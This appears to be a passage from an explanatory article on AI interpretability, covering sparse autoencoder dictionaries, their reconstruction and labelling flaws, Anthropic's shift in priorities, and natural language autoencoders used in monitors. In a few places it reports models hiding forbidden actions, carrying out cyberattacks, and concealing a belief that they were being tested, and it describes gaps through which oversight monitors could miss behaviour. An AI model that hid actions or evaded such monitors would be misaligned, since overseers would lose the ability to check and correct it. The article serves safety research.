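f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂
```

Here x is the list of activations, f contains the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ is often a ReLU. Each column of W₂ holds the pattern of activations that one feature stands for. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. A common version, which *Position* (2025) describes, minimises:

```
loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths
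```

The second term rewards the network for using few features. Suppose x has two numbers, and the dictionary contains "money" as (1, 0), "request" as (0, 1) and "refund request" as (0.7, 0.7). If x is (2.1, 2.1), the dictionary can reconstruct it with "money" and "request" at a strength of 2.1 each, or with "refund request" alone at a strength of 3. Both reconstructions are exact, but the one with a single feature has a lower total strength, 3 instead of 4.2. In this way, a dictionary can have more features than x has numbers.

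Training produces features without names. A language model usually writes the labels, after reading passages that activate each feature strongly.

Concept induction starts with an existing ontology and looks for concepts that fit a neuron, whereas a dictionary's features come from the network's own activations. An ordinary dictionary has no relations or axioms. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy of up to four layers, much like an ontology's "every C is a D" relation, but the hierarchy has no rules linking features to actions, such as "if these features are active, the assistant deletes the file".

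### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Researchers can test a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and running the rest of the model as normal. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the modified model a proxy for the original. It is a kind of surrogate, so its outputs can differ from the original's.

One measure of the difference is loss recovered, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) defines so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent and replacing every activation with zero scores 0:

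```
loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)
```

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12. The dictionary then recovers 98 per cent of the loss, yet the increase of 0.2 means that the model typically gives the correct token 18 per cent less probability. The probability of a 100-token passage falls by a factor of almost 500 million.

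The share of variance a dictionary explains can be even more misleading. In some models, one direction in the activations varies so much more than the others that reconstructing it well almost guarantees a high score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes this direction from the measurement. If the direction accounts for a share w of the total variance, the unexplained share of variance in the other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Across the models in the study, dictionaries using 64 features at a time left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

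Adding features doesn't make a dictionary easier to read. Some dictionaries now have millions of features, and reading a million labels nonstop at ten seconds each would take almost four months. A reader interested in one conversation can skip most of them, but if 64 features are active at each token, a 500-token reply still produces 32,000 activations to interpret.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that many of these features are "boring", because they concern syntax or particular words. To address this, they average the activations over a whole message before training the dictionary, so the reader gets one short list of features per message. In one example, a model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary dictionary's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged dictionary's strongest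 feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Averaging also loses detail. A language model acting as judge picked the right message from ten 95 per cent of the time using ordinary features, but 74 per cent of the time using averaged ones. However, it chose the averaged features as a full description of a message 77 per cent of the time.

### How reliable are the labels?

A label can fit the passages that activate a feature most strongly and still be wrong elsewhere. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, a fault in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature activates instead. A feature labelled "request to delete a file" might not activate for some kinds of file, so an overseer who searched for it would miss those requests.

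Rewording a text can also make a feature disappear. Many dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, so a feature just above the cutoff in one wording may fall just below it in another. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that this happens mainly to rare features, and that a dictionary can become less reliable as it gains features. This is a serious weakness for an overseer looking for rare behaviour.

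The vocabulary depends partly on chance. When researchers retrain a dictionary from a different random starting point, some features don't reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the labels of stable and unstable features, using only labels that accurately predicted when their feature was active. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent for unstable features and 32.0 per cent for stable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling, so the features an overseer is likely to care about may be more reproducible than average.

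Good label scores don't prove that a trained dictionary reflects how the model works. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of some dictionaries at random values and trained only the rest. The labels for these dictionaries scored about as well as those for fully trained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

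Dictionaries can still help find things nobody thought to look for, which is how *Position* recommends using them. For this purpose, a label only has to help an engineer choose a good experiment. For example, if a feature labelled "user is a child" is active before an assistant refuses a request, the engineer can change the user's stated age and see whether the refusal disappears.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

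In December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. The team had aimed to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that explaining a network completely has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

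Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer reveal what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic needs to investigate cases where its models have behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

One promising approach is to translate a language model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model. The first copy learns to describe an activation in writing, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

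Leaving something important out of the description would make the activation harder for the second copy to reconstruct. The tests of textual explanations for small agents used a similar idea, but compared actions instead of activations. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle use a phrase in a sense that only they share, which would mislead a person reading it.

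The descriptions became more informative as training continued. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which the researchers confirmed with other methods. Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

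Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Their explanations are also local. A description of one activation may show that the model represents the current conversation as a possible test, but not how the model would behave in a conversation nobody has tried.

### The case for seeking a complete account

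That limitation is a strong reason to keep seeking complete accounts. A monitor can detect a hidden tendency only when it affects the monitored activations, whereas a complete account could reveal it in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Supporters of basic research also argue that scientists can rarely predict which discoveries will be useful, so choosing projects for quick results may rule out the most important ones.

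In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the AI company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that complete accounts may be more achievable than most researchers think. Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that they had to untangle these concepts before studying anything else.

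Cammarata thinks this was mostly a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, researchers can study the neurons directly and avoid the errors that a dictionary introduces.

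From early checks on the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on how broadly a researcher defines "one job" and whether weak activations count. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

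Even a correct label for every neuron would not by itself explain the policy, because a reader would still need to know how the neurons combine to produce an action. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. His figure may be consistent with Cammarata's 90 per cent, since knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the network does with it.

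The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want explanations mainly for surprising behaviour in new situations. In related work, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. But an average over typical texts could hide a neuron that matters only in rare ones. The forum writer proposes testing the explanations on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn within a single prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. An explanation would pass if it predicted the model's behaviour better than someone could by reading the prompt alone.
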